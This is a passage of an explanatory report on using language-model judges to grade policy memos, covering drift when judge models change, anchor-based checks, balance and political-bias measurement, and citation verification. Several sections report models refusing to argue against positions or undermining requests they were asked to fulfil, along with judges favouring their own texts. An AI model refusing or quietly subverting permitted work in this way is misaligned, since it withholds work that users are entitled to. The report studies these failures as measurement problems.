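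| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral gave 93 percent of the 300 proposals the same score. Only about 21 scored anything else, so most of the 90 places in the top 30 percent had to go to tied proposals. Choosing 90 at random would change 70 percent of the selection on average, which is not much more than the 59 percent observed.

Reading the new Mistral model's reasons would not have revealed that its scores had bunched together. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same model's scores did not bunch together when it judged code reviews. A judge could therefore work well on essays but fail on memos, or work with one ministry's prompt but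 fail with another's.

Replacing Mistral also explains only part of the 59 percent, since the old version was already erratic. Zhang and Yang ran each version twice and found that the replacement added only 14 percentage points to the turnover that repeat runs produced anyway. Changing Gemma added 35 points, the most of the three models, although Gemma's average score hardly moved. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest, so the shifts partly canceled out.

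The change in Qwen's scoring was mainly a shift of the whole scale. A simple correction calibrated on 40 or more proposals typically removed about four-fifths of the average shift. But even a correction fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Such corrections are good enough for comparing yearly averages, but not for deciding whether a particular memo passes.

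### Checking for drift with 20 anchor memos

Exam organizations check for drift with trend scoring, in which raters rescore a sample of old responses and analysts compare the new scores with the original ones. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) notes that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another. A ministry could also use trend scoring.

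1. Pick 20 memos at random from last year's and have experts score them. These are the anchor set, and their text must never change.
2. In January, run the judge on all 20 and store the scores.
3. In June, run the current judge on the same memos with the same rubric and settings.
4. Subtract each memo's January score from its June score.
5. Test whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce.
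6. Check the spread and order of the scores as well as their average.

Suppose the 20 differences, sorted, are −14, −12, −11, −10, −9, −8, −7, −6, −6, −5, −4, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. They average −4.0, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The paired *t*-test divides the average by its standard error:

*t* = −4.0 / (6.2 / √20) = −4.0 / 1.39 ≈ −2.9

With 20 memos, a value beyond ±2.09 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so the judge has very probably become harsher. The 95 percent confidence interval for the shift is −6.9 to −1.1.

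Pairing makes it possible to detect the shift with only 20 memos. If the ministry had compared 20 memos from January with 20 different ones from June, and memos' scores had a standard deviation of 10, the standard error would have been 3.2 instead of 1.39. A 4-point shift would then have been hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between memos. Even with pairing, a test on 20 memos will detect a 4-point shift only about four times in five and will miss most smaller shifts.

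For step 6, the ministry needs to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. The standard deviation of 6.2 here is close to the 6 points expected from run noise alone in Sunkavalli's audit. This suggests that the judge's scores shifted up or down overall, but its criteria for ranking one analysis above another stayed the same. A much wider spread, or more changes in ranking than in repeat runs, would suggest that the criteria had changed.

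Zhang and Yang would reject a new judge that gave the same score to more than half of the anchors, which means at least 11 of the 20 memos here. They chose their thresholds after seeing much of their data. They say the full check needs at least about 24 anchors, so 20 is slightly too few. Anchors can also understate a shift. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors but by 0.73 on the larger pool.

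How a ministry chooses its anchors can make a stable judge appear to drift. It might want equal numbers of weak, middling and strong memos, even though weak ones are rare. Suppose all memos average 74, the anchors average 66, and the judge's reliability is 0.7. Some of the low scores were low by chance, so if the judge's standard stays the same, the anchors' expected average on rescoring is 74 + 0.7 × (66 − 74), or 68.4, a rise of 2.4 points. If the judge had become 4 points harsher, the anchors' average would drop by only 1.6.

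In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the ordinary paired *t*-test produced far too many false alarms when they chose equal numbers of responses from each score level. Their remedy is to score the responses twice on the first occasion, compare the later scores with the second set within each level of the first score, and combine the results across levels. This reduced false alarms to about 2 percent. The ministry can adapt this method by running the judge twice in January, choosing anchors by the first score and using the second as the baseline.

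### Telling a change in the judge from a change in the writers

Suppose the average score of new memos also fell from 74 to 68 between January and June. The writers may have become worse, or the judge may have become harsher. The anchor memos can separate the two explanations because their text is fixed, so changes in the writers' work can't affect the anchor scores.

| Anchor memos | New memos | Likely explanation |
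|---|---|---|
| No change | Scores fall | The new memos are weaker, or their topics are harder |
| Scores fall | Scores fall equally | The judge is harsher |
| Scores fall | No change | The judge is harsher and the new memos are better |

In the example, the anchors' scores fell by 4 points and the new memos' scores fell by 6, which leaves a 2-point fall to attribute to the writers. But the judge's shift could be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.9 points, so the writers' part could range from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 0.9, even before allowing for chance in the new memos. The ministry therefore has almost no evidence that its staff changed, although it has good evidence that the judge did.

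*Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) describes a program that automates this reasoning for AI products that a judge monitors continuously. One alarm detects falling scores on new outputs, and another detects changes in the gap between the judge's scores and human scores on fixed anchors. If only the score alarm goes off, the program identifies the system that writes the outputs as the cause. If the anchor alarm goes off, the program identifies the judge as the cause, even if the score alarm went off slightly earlier. A setting called the guard window determines how much earlier it can be.

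Continuous monitoring needs a different test, because each repeated test is another chance of a false alarm. A ministry that ran an independent test at the 5 percent level every month would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li found that repeating a common test after every new score gave false alarms in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

In Li's replacement, the program starts with one imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets that the judge's scores have moved. It checks the total after every score and raises an alarm if the dollar has grown to $20. If the scores haven't moved, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however many scores it checks.

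In one trial, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and was slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors, Li's method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, rescored less often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. It never attributed the change to the writing system, but this was an easy test because a more lenient judge can't set off an alarm for falling scores. In a harder test on chatbot answers, a stricter prompt lowered most scores, and the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

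Li's method needed far more anchors than the ministry's 20, partly because it compares each new score with the average gap across all anchors, not with the judge's earlier score for the same text. For a ministry that checks its judge only when the model changes, the paired test is simpler and gets more information from each memo.

The paired test doesn't use the experts' scores, because subtracting one judge score from the other cancels them out. But the ministry needs the experts' scores to decide which version of the judge is better. If the experts' average for the 20 memos was 70 and the judge's fell from 74 to 70, the new version is closer to the experts' standard, and adding 4 points back would be a mistake.

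Those expert scores can also go out of date. Once the graders decide that "feasible" includes legal feasibility, the old expert score for an anchor memo with a legal obstacle is too high. A judge that applied the new definition correctly would then seem to have become too harsh. The experts should rescore the anchors under the new definition, and the ministry should rerun the judge on them to set a new baseline.

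## Judging balance

A rubric for policy memos may also include balance as a criterion. Like feasibility, balance is open to interpretation by graders, and it can mean at least three things.

| Meaning | What the grader compares | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | A writer's responses to two mirrored requests, such as the case for a congestion charge and the case against it | Both responses |
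| Inclusion | The opposing views that appear in one text | The text |
| Proportion | The weight the text gives each view and the strength of the evidence for it | The text and the evidence |

Suppose eight cities with a flat charge have published traffic counts. Traffic fell by 10 to 20 percent in seven and did not change in the eighth. An analyst writes a memo with 200 words arguing that the charge would cut traffic and 200 arguing that it wouldn't, then calls the evidence mixed. The memo passes the test of inclusion, since the mayor reads both views, but fails the test of proportion because it gives one city as much weight as seven. A better memo would give the eighth city a sentence or two and suggest why it differed. A judge that rewarded phrases such as "on the other hand" might well prefer the worse memo.

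Treating both sides equally can also conflict with representing the evidence in proportion. If someone asked the analyst for the strongest case on each side, one response could cite evidence from seven cities and the other from only one. A grader who expected equally strong evidence in both would penalize the analyst for reporting the evidence accurately.

On questions of value, which traffic counts can't settle, a balanced memo would explain which priorities favor which option.

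### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Researchers can test equal treatment on a large scale because they can write mirrored requests without first settling what the evidence supports. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published that November, the developer of the Claude models gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The requests ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the responses on three measures:

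- **Even-handedness:** whether both responses are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side through counterarguments, caveats or statements of uncertainty.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

Even-handedness is a measure of equal treatment, and opposing perspectives is a measure of inclusion. The test has no measure of proportion.

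| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. All six models tested are now old, but the results show that even-handedness is different from acknowledging opposing views. Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often, yet Grok 4 scored 30 points higher on even-handedness.

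### What agreement between graders shows

Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness verdicts and with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. Anthropic concludes that models were substantially more consistent than people.

All these percentages include chance agreement. The six models' average score for even-handedness was about 90 percent, and two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent of them. At that pass rate, 92 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56, and 85 percent to about 0.17. The people may have graded a different mix of pairs, so this comparison is rough.

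The models were probably more consistent than people, but they could have been consistently wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, and these graders also shared a rubric, so they could make the same mistakes. For example, if two graders both treat a polite, noncommittal reply as fair, they will agree on every such reply, but both will be wrong whenever the opposite request received a full argument. People bring different politics to the task, so some of their disagreement may reflect a real dispute about what is fair.

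*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that judges can agree on the wrong standard. In the study, 11 models argued for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. Three models then graded pairs of these texts with a rubric based on Anthropic's. Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.9 percent of the pairs and GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2 percent.

| Judges | Kappa |
|---|---|
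| Command-A and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 |
| Command-A and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 |

Amayuelas and colleagues chose Gemini as their judge and rejected the two judges that agreed most with each other, although agreement alone would have ruled Gemini out. When they read 12 of the cases that Gemini had failed and GPT-5.4-mini had passed, they agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of these, the model being judged had listed the arguments it was supposed to make and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4-mini apparently accepted any substantial reply as help with the request. Twelve cases are few, though, and no independent raters graded the pairs.

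Raw agreement alone would have hidden much of this problem. A kappa of 0.28 with those pass rates implies Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini agreed on about 88 percent of pairs, not far below the 92 percent in Anthropic's test.

Anthropic's graders also interpreted their rubric differently. According to the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, or in which one side received a clearly more persuasive argument, while Claude graded such pairs as failing.

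Adding judges helps less when they tend to be wrong on the same cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that majority voting did not reliably improve verdicts because the judges' errors were not independent. By its formula, if three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 90 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 82 percent of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

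Comparisons between topics may be more trustworthy than overall pass rates. All three of Amayuelas and colleagues' judges found the most failures on gender, immigration and climate change. All three also found that models usually gave more help to the side arguing for a position than to the side arguing against it. A count of refusals that didn't rely on a model judge supports this, since models refused to argue against a position almost three times as often as they refused to argue for one.

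### When a company's model grades its own neutrality

An obvious objection to Anthropic's test is that Sonnet 4.5 graded its own responses and those of its competitors. Anthropic trains Claude to meet Anthropic's own definition of even-handedness, so a Claude grader may favor the style Claude learned. The Claude models also ran with standing instructions to be balanced (a system prompt), while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without a system prompt.

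To address the worry about self-grading, Anthropic had Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 regrade a subsample (250 prompts for GPT-5). Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness scores for the models correlated with Opus 4.1's at more than 0.99 and with GPT-5's at 0.86. For opposing perspectives, the correlation with GPT-5 was 0.76. Sonnet 4.5 also scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models, which is evidence against crude favoritism.

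This is only a partial answer. Opus 4.1 is another Anthropic model, so GPT-5 was the only outside grader. With just six models, one very low score can produce a high correlation even if the graders disagree about the other five. Only 3 points separated the top four models, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed on 8 percent of verdicts, so the check can't confirm the order of those four. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, so the size of its shortfall is also uncertain.

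Amayuelas and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing the verdicts each of their three judges gave on its own texts with other judges' verdicts on the same texts.

| Judge | Pass rate for its own texts, minus the other judges' average | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Command-A | +12.9 points | +9.9 to +16.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.2 points | −2.0 to +2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.5 points | −1.4 to 0.0 |

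Command-A's 12.9 points are too many to attribute to chance, but some of them may reflect general leniency rather than self-preference, since a judge that is lenient with every model is also lenient with itself. Command-A's kappa of 0.61 with GPT-5.4-mini implies that Command-A passed at least about 94 percent of all the pairs, compared with an average of 92 percent for the other two judges.

Gemini's small difference in the table is weak evidence that it doesn't favor its own texts. It passed 99.6 percent of them in the main run, and since the difference is small, the other judges must also have passed nearly all of them. That left Gemini almost no room to overrate them. GPT-5.4-mini is better evidence that self-preference isn't inevitable, because it was lenient overall but no more lenient toward its own texts than the other judges were.

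*Poli-Bias* (2026) compares models' responses to matching requests about two countries in a conflict, and it uses several safeguards when judging them. Its main judge comes from a developer with no model in the test. The researchers also rescored every pair with a second judge and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. They tested hiding the countries' names too, which changed the scores only slightly. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* similarly suggests grading a text both with and without its source named. A ministry could grade a memo with and without the name of the party or department behind it.

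### Where the center is

A judge only has to compare two responses to test for equal treatment. Placing a single text on a left-right scale is harder because the judge also has to assume where the political center is, and that assumption may be wrong.

Most models lean left on political questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a study in which Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 models and most of the answers were left of center. It warns that these tests were designed for people and don't show how models behave in practical work. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research more relevant to judging, in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones, though the outlets may have differed in quality.

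In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested where their judges placed the political center by having them score three control texts from −100 (right) to +100 (left). They chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because these models' own answers had ranged from right to left in early tests.

| Control text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 |
| Written to be balanced | +15.5 |
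| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 |

The judges agreed closely. Their scores for the balanced text had a standard deviation of 1.6, and their pairwise kappas were 0.84 to 0.91. Khetan and Khetan conclude that current judges do not score neutral text as perfectly centered.

That is one explanation, but there was only one balanced text, and it may have leaned left. The scoring formula could also be responsible. Judges rate each text on ten traits, half of them liberal and half conservative. "Nuanced pragmatism" appears to be one of the liberal traits and "moral certainty" one of the conservative ones. A text that weighs both sides will tend to score high on pragmatism and low on certainty. If the traits had equal weight, a text with full marks for pragmatism, none for certainty and evenly matched scores on the rest would get +20 without favoring any left-wing policy.

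The judges would agree under all three explanations, so their agreement doesn't show which one is right. But it is evidence against the idea that each judge scored the text by its distance from the judge's own politics, because Grok and GPT would then have given different scores.

A mirrored text could help. Suppose a writer swaps the two sides, so that every concession and closing line that favored the left now favors the right. Let *T* be the lean of the original text and *J* the error from the judges and the formula. Then

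original score = *J* + *T*

mirrored score = *J* − *T*

The average of the two scores, *J*, measures how far off-center the judges or the formula are, and half the difference between the scores, *T*, measures how far off-center the original text is. If the mirrored text scored −15.5, *J* would be 0 and the original text would be off-center. If it scored +15.5, like the original, *T* would be 0 and the fault would lie with the judges or the formula. A score of +5.5 would mean that both contributed, with *J* at 10.5 and *T* at 5. Researchers would need many such pairs because facts are harder to swap than opinions.

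Claude's average score on the benchmark was +24.8 and Grok's was −7.8. If the judges and the formula add 15.5 points to every text, the correct scores are +9.3 and −23.3. Grok would be further from the center than Claude, but the gap between them would be the same.

Researchers can also check a judge against human ratings. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared a panel of three model judges with three volunteers from their lab. Across 100 texts, the panel's average stance scores correlated with the volunteers' average at 0.63. Fu and colleagues chose the type of text on which the judges agreed least, so the panel may do better on other types. But a constant error doesn't affect correlation, so the panel could still have placed every text too far to the left.

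Fu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by measuring how a model's stance changes when the user reveals an opinion, so any constant error cancels out. They also had the judges flag texts that gave only one side's facts. The flagged share rose from 9 to 28 percent when the user stated an opinion, but the volunteers checked only the stance scores, not these flags. If an analyst tells a model that the mayor favors a congestion charge, the model's memo may therefore be more likely to leave out the evidence against one.

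### Weight within a long text

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) comes closer to testing proportion. Four models rated the neutrality of articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. The instructions defined neutrality partly as presenting significant viewpoints proportionally and not exaggerating fringe views.

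The judges had very different thresholds for calling an article neutral. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25 percent of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 86.9 percent neutral. A ministry that accepted only neutral texts would therefore reject far more of these articles with Claude as the judge. All four judges gave the same rating only 24 percent of the time, although their ratings were usually within one point of each other on a five-point scale.

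All four judges rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, including Grok, whose ratings of the two differed least. Any preference Grok had for its own writing was therefore too weak to reverse the result. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the judges' ratings with human ratings.

The judges may also have done little to assess proportion. They rated each article on its own, so they had to compare the weight it gave each view with what they already knew. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the instructions and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of ratings stayed the same, which the researchers took as a sign that the results did not depend on the definition. But this also suggests that the judges mostly applied their own idea of neutrality and that the instruction about proportion made little difference. The ministry should give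 any judge of the congestion-charge memo the eight cities' traffic counts and check that changing those counts changes the score.

A judge's view of proportion also depends on the weights in its rubric. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, from a Harvard-led team, is unusually open about its weights. It scores AI policies on how strongly they relate to five goals, which the team chose from a list of ten. Within the safety goal, testing requirements carry 25 percent of the weight and whistleblower protections carry 10 percent. The experts the team interviewed found the numerical weights too abstract to criticize, so the team based them on the emphasis in existing policies, the experts' general comments and its own judgment.

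Different weights can change the winner, as with the earlier rubric for the congestion-charge memo. With the published weights, a bill that scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblowers narrowly beats one that scores 50 and 90 but is otherwise equal. If the two criteria carried equal weight, the second bill would clearly win. A judge could apply either set of weights perfectly, so its accuracy in applying them can't show which bill is better.

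The team also reports that commercial models "flatten" policies, meaning they score a policy almost entirely on its main theme. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave 100 for antitrust, but for industrial policy Gemini gave 2.5 and Grok gave 0. The team's own program gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 generally spread their scores more widely than Gemini and Grok did.

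However, the program is a weak standard for comparison. It measures how similar a policy's wording is to the rubric's, and the team acknowledges that this method can compress scores into a narrow range. On average, it scored the 20 policies chosen to exemplify safety policy slightly higher for national security than for safety. The commercial models may be missing secondary themes, or the program may be finding themes that are barely present. If the models are missing secondary themes, a judge could classify a memo as being about traffic and overlook how little it says about low-income drivers.

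### Do judges mark down positions they reject?

A judge might also score a sound memo lower because it disagrees with the recommendation. No study appears to test this directly. The closest one varies the writer's beliefs instead of the judge's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded the positions of four models on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had the models argue both for and against those positions. The models won more debates when they defended their own positions. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model, it tended to give higher ratings to the one that contradicted that model's position, especially for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues note that a judge's beliefs may affect how easily an argument persuades it, but they did not measure those beliefs.

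A direct test could start with the pair of equally strong memos suggested earlier, one recommending the flat charge and the other parking fees with bus lanes. Before showing the memos to any judge, researchers would ask each judge many times which policy the city should choose. They would then compare the scores from judges that usually chose opposite policies. If every judge scored the flat-charge memo 4 points higher, that memo might be better. If each judge instead gave the higher score to the memo recommending its usual choice, that would be good evidence of bias, especially if the pattern held across many policies.

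They could also plant the same error in both memos, such as counting 300 working days a year instead of 250 when forecasting revenue. A biased judge might catch the error more often in the memo it was biased against. A ministry using that judge would then need to worry more about missed errors in the memos the judge favored than about harsh scores for the others.

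## Judging sourcing

A grader has to know the evidence to tell whether a memo gives each view its due weight. The memo's citations show where the analyst found that evidence, and a program can look up many of them without an expert's help. Such a program usually checks support, or whether a source backs up the claim that cites it. Source quality has to be judged separately, because an analyst can accurately report a worthless study.

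### Checking citations step by step

Suppose the congestion-charge memo contains the sentence "A flat charge may cut traffic by 15 percent without harming shops" and links to another city's evaluation of its own charge. An automated check has five steps, any of which can fail.

1. **Split the text into claims.** This sentence contains two, one about traffic and one about shops. A model may drop the second, or change "may cut" to "cuts" in the first. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the fact check that follows.
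2. **Match each claim to its citations.** A link at the end of a paragraph may cover the last sentence or all of them. A program that looks only for links will also miss a source that the analyst names in words.
3. **Retrieve the source.** The link may be dead, or the page may have changed since the analyst read it. A working link may lead to a summary page that lacks the relevant figure.
4. **Decide whether the source supports the claim.** A model compares the two. It may overlook a table, or accept a page on the right topic that gives a different number.
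5. **Aggregate the verdicts.** The program turns them into percentages, which usually count a trivial claim as much as a decisive one.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), based on work at the accounting firm PwC, gives the example of a report that describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and links to a calculus textbook. A program confirms that the link works. A model then labels the textbook relevant, because it covers Taylor series, but labels the claim unsupported, because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

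Citations often link to a working, relevant source that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web and write cited reports. For the strongest models, over 94 percent of links worked and over 80 percent of sources were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent of claims passed a fact check against the source. According to Leung and colleagues, factual accuracy in that study fell by about 42 percent as the number of searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

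When a reference has no link, it is also unclear whether the source exists. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged whether 100 references were valid, and half were not. The models' average accuracy was 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The only model above 50 percent caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. A ministry would do better to have a program look up each reference in a library catalog than to ask a model whether the reference seems real.

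### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of claims that the cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. Suppose the congestion-charge memo makes 20 factual claims and has 30 citations. If the sources fully support 15 of the claims and 24 of the citations support their claims, recall is 75% and precision is 80%.

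citation recall = 15 / 20 = 0.75

citation precision = 24 / 30 = 0.80

Low recall means readers can't rely on some of the claims. Low precision means some citations are padding or errors, even if other citations support the same claims.

Benchmarks differ in how they calculate citation precision. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that counts a citation toward precision even if it supports only part of a claim. It also calculates precision for each claim and then averages the results. If one claim's only citation is good and another claim has one good citation out of four, pooling all five gives a precision of 0.40, while averaging by claim gives 0.63.

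### What both numbers miss

Neither number depends on which claims lack support. If the five unsupported claims all concern the history of road pricing, the mayor can ignore them. If one of them is the forecast that a flat charge would cut traffic by 15 percent, the $51 million revenue estimate and the recommendation both lose their basis. Recall is 0.75 in either case. A ministry could therefore mark the claims that the recommendation depends on and require support for each. People rather than the judge should probably do the marking, since Hwang and colleagues found that experts and the judge often picked different claims as the most central in a report.

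Omissions are harder to detect, because a program can't check a claim that the memo doesn't make. In the earlier example, traffic fell in seven of the eight cities that had published counts. An analyst who cites those seven accurately and leaves out the eighth can score 1.00 on both measures.

To catch the omission, a grader needs a list of what the memo should cover. ScholarQA-CS2 separately measures answer recall, the share of necessary points that a report includes. A model compiles the list of necessary points by pooling points from several reports on the same question. Experts preferred these lists to human-written ones, but if every report in the pool left out the eighth city, the list would too. *Mind2Report* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead had business experts write the key points for 200 commercial questions. Neither benchmark specifically tests for missing contrary evidence.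 A ministry could test for this by deleting the eighth city from a good memo and checking whether the judge lowers the memo's evidence score.

Several citations can also rely on the same data. Suppose ten reports each estimate the effect of a flat charge with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the estimates are independent, their average has a standard error of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. If all ten use one city's traffic survey, the standard error of the average is still 5 points. Citation precision is 1.00 in both cases, so a grader would have to trace each report to its data and count the distinct datasets.

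### How accurately models judge support

Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a long report on 25 topics, after planting errors in about 60 percent of the claims. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the disagreements. On whether the citation supported the claim, the judges' agreement with the reference labels ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. The differences in accuracy between the judges could be due to chance.

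The judges rarely accepted a planted error, rejecting about 86 percent of the subtlest ones, such as understated numbers, and nearly all claims that reversed the truth. Their main error was rejecting sound citations. The table applies the error rates of two judges to the memo with 24 sound citations and 6 faulty ones. The rates for accepting faulty citations follow from the judges' published accuracy scores.

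| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound citations rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Share of faulty citations accepted | 14% | 2% |
| Precision reported for the memo (correct value 0.80) | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Citations rejected, out of 30 | 10 | 17 |
| Faulty citations among those rejected, out of 6 | 5 | 6 |

The two models have nearly the same kappa, 0.58 and 0.59, but would give very different reports on the memo. If *m* is the share of sound citations that a judge rejects and *f* the share of faulty ones that it accepts, a ministry can correct the reported precision:

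corrected precision = (reported precision − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

For GPT-5.4-mini, this gives (0.68 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.18 − 0.14), or about 0.80. The ministry would have to measure both rates on its own memos, because a report full of planted errors isn't typical. The correction also doesn't identify the faulty citations. To find them, an official could reread only the citations the judge rejected. With GPT-5.4-mini, the official would read 10 sources instead of 30 and find five of the six faults.

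This shortcut works only if the judge is strict, and some judges are lenient. Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers assess 80 claims about computer science from AI-written reports. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them 69 percent of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75 percent of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85 percent of the disagreements over full support, the judge accepted a claim that a researcher had rejected. By the researchers' standard, it wrongly accepted about a quarter of the claims, which would have made its estimate of citation recall about 22 points too high. An official who reread only the rejected claims would have missed most of the errors.

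The studies used different models, claims and instructions, any of which could explain why one found strict judges and the other a lenient one. Hwang and colleagues told the researchers to require support for every aspect of a claim. They also found that unclear writing caused part of the disagreement. Agreement rose to 75 and 81 percent when they excluded the reports by Elicit, a system whose claims often confused the researchers.

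People don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim either. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 43 of 49 claims, or 88 percent. Three model judges agreed with one annotator 90 to 95 percent of the time and with the other 80 to 90 percent. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. The annotators labeled mostly different claims, which may explain some of the difference in agreement rates. Still, a judge's measured accuracy could easily shift by several points depending on who provides the labels.

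Agreement can be higher when the categories are clear. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to classify citation failures on five dimensions. The model's kappa with the majority verdict of three people was 0.79 to 0.88, and Krippendorff's alpha among the people was at least 0.81. Comparing the model with a majority verdict makes it look somewhat better, but the result suggests that precise definitions can matter as much as a powerful model.

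Under Leung and colleagues' rubric, judges deciding whether a source was relevant had to consider whether it provided supporting information, which overlaps with the separate criterion of support. The six models that proposed the labels disagreed on 263 relevance decisions but only 115 support decisions. They disagreed most often over sources that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim.

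### Why policy claims need more than true and false

Suppose the other city's evaluation found that traffic fell by 12 to 18 percent in the first year and that bus delays fell by a statistically insignificant amount. It also reports that shopkeepers blame the charge for lower sales, while the transport agency blames a recession. An analyst could cite the evaluation for any of these claims.

| Claim in the memo | Relation to the source | What the analyst should do |
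|---|---|---|
| Traffic fell by 12 to 18 percent in the first year | The source states it | Keep it |
| Traffic fell by more than a tenth | It follows from the source | Keep it and give the figures |
| Traffic and bus delays both fell significantly | Partly right | Correct the part about buses |
| The charge hurt shops | One side of a dispute | Report both explanations |
| The charge reduced asthma | The source doesn't mention it | Find another source or cut it |
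| Traffic did not change | The source contradicts it | Correct it |

A judge that could answer only "supported" or "not supported" would probably reject the last four claims, although each needs a different fix. It might also reject the second claim because its wording doesn't appear in the source.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a RAND benchmark in which AI systems sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. The categories show how systems handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. The baseline systems tested chose the right category 48 to 54 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but this evidence is unusually direct because both the claims and the sources concern policy.

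Six categories are harder than two, so these scores aren't comparable with accuracy on yes-or-no tests. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) tests whether misleading documents confuse models. Its dataset draws on political claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact rated on a six-point scale, but includes only those rated "true" or "false". That suits its purpose, but a good score would be weak evidence of how well a model handles half-true claims, which are probably more common in policy memos than outright falsehoods.

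RAND's benchmark doesn't yet cover claims that depend on several documents, such as "Traffic fell in most cities with a flat charge", which a judge would need all eight cities' counts to check. Abdurahaman and colleagues leave such claims to future work. They also found that AI systems struggled to write complex test claims, and they had to correct much of the output. A ministry that wants to test its own judge will therefore probably need its analysts to write most of the half-true claims themselves.

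### Source quality

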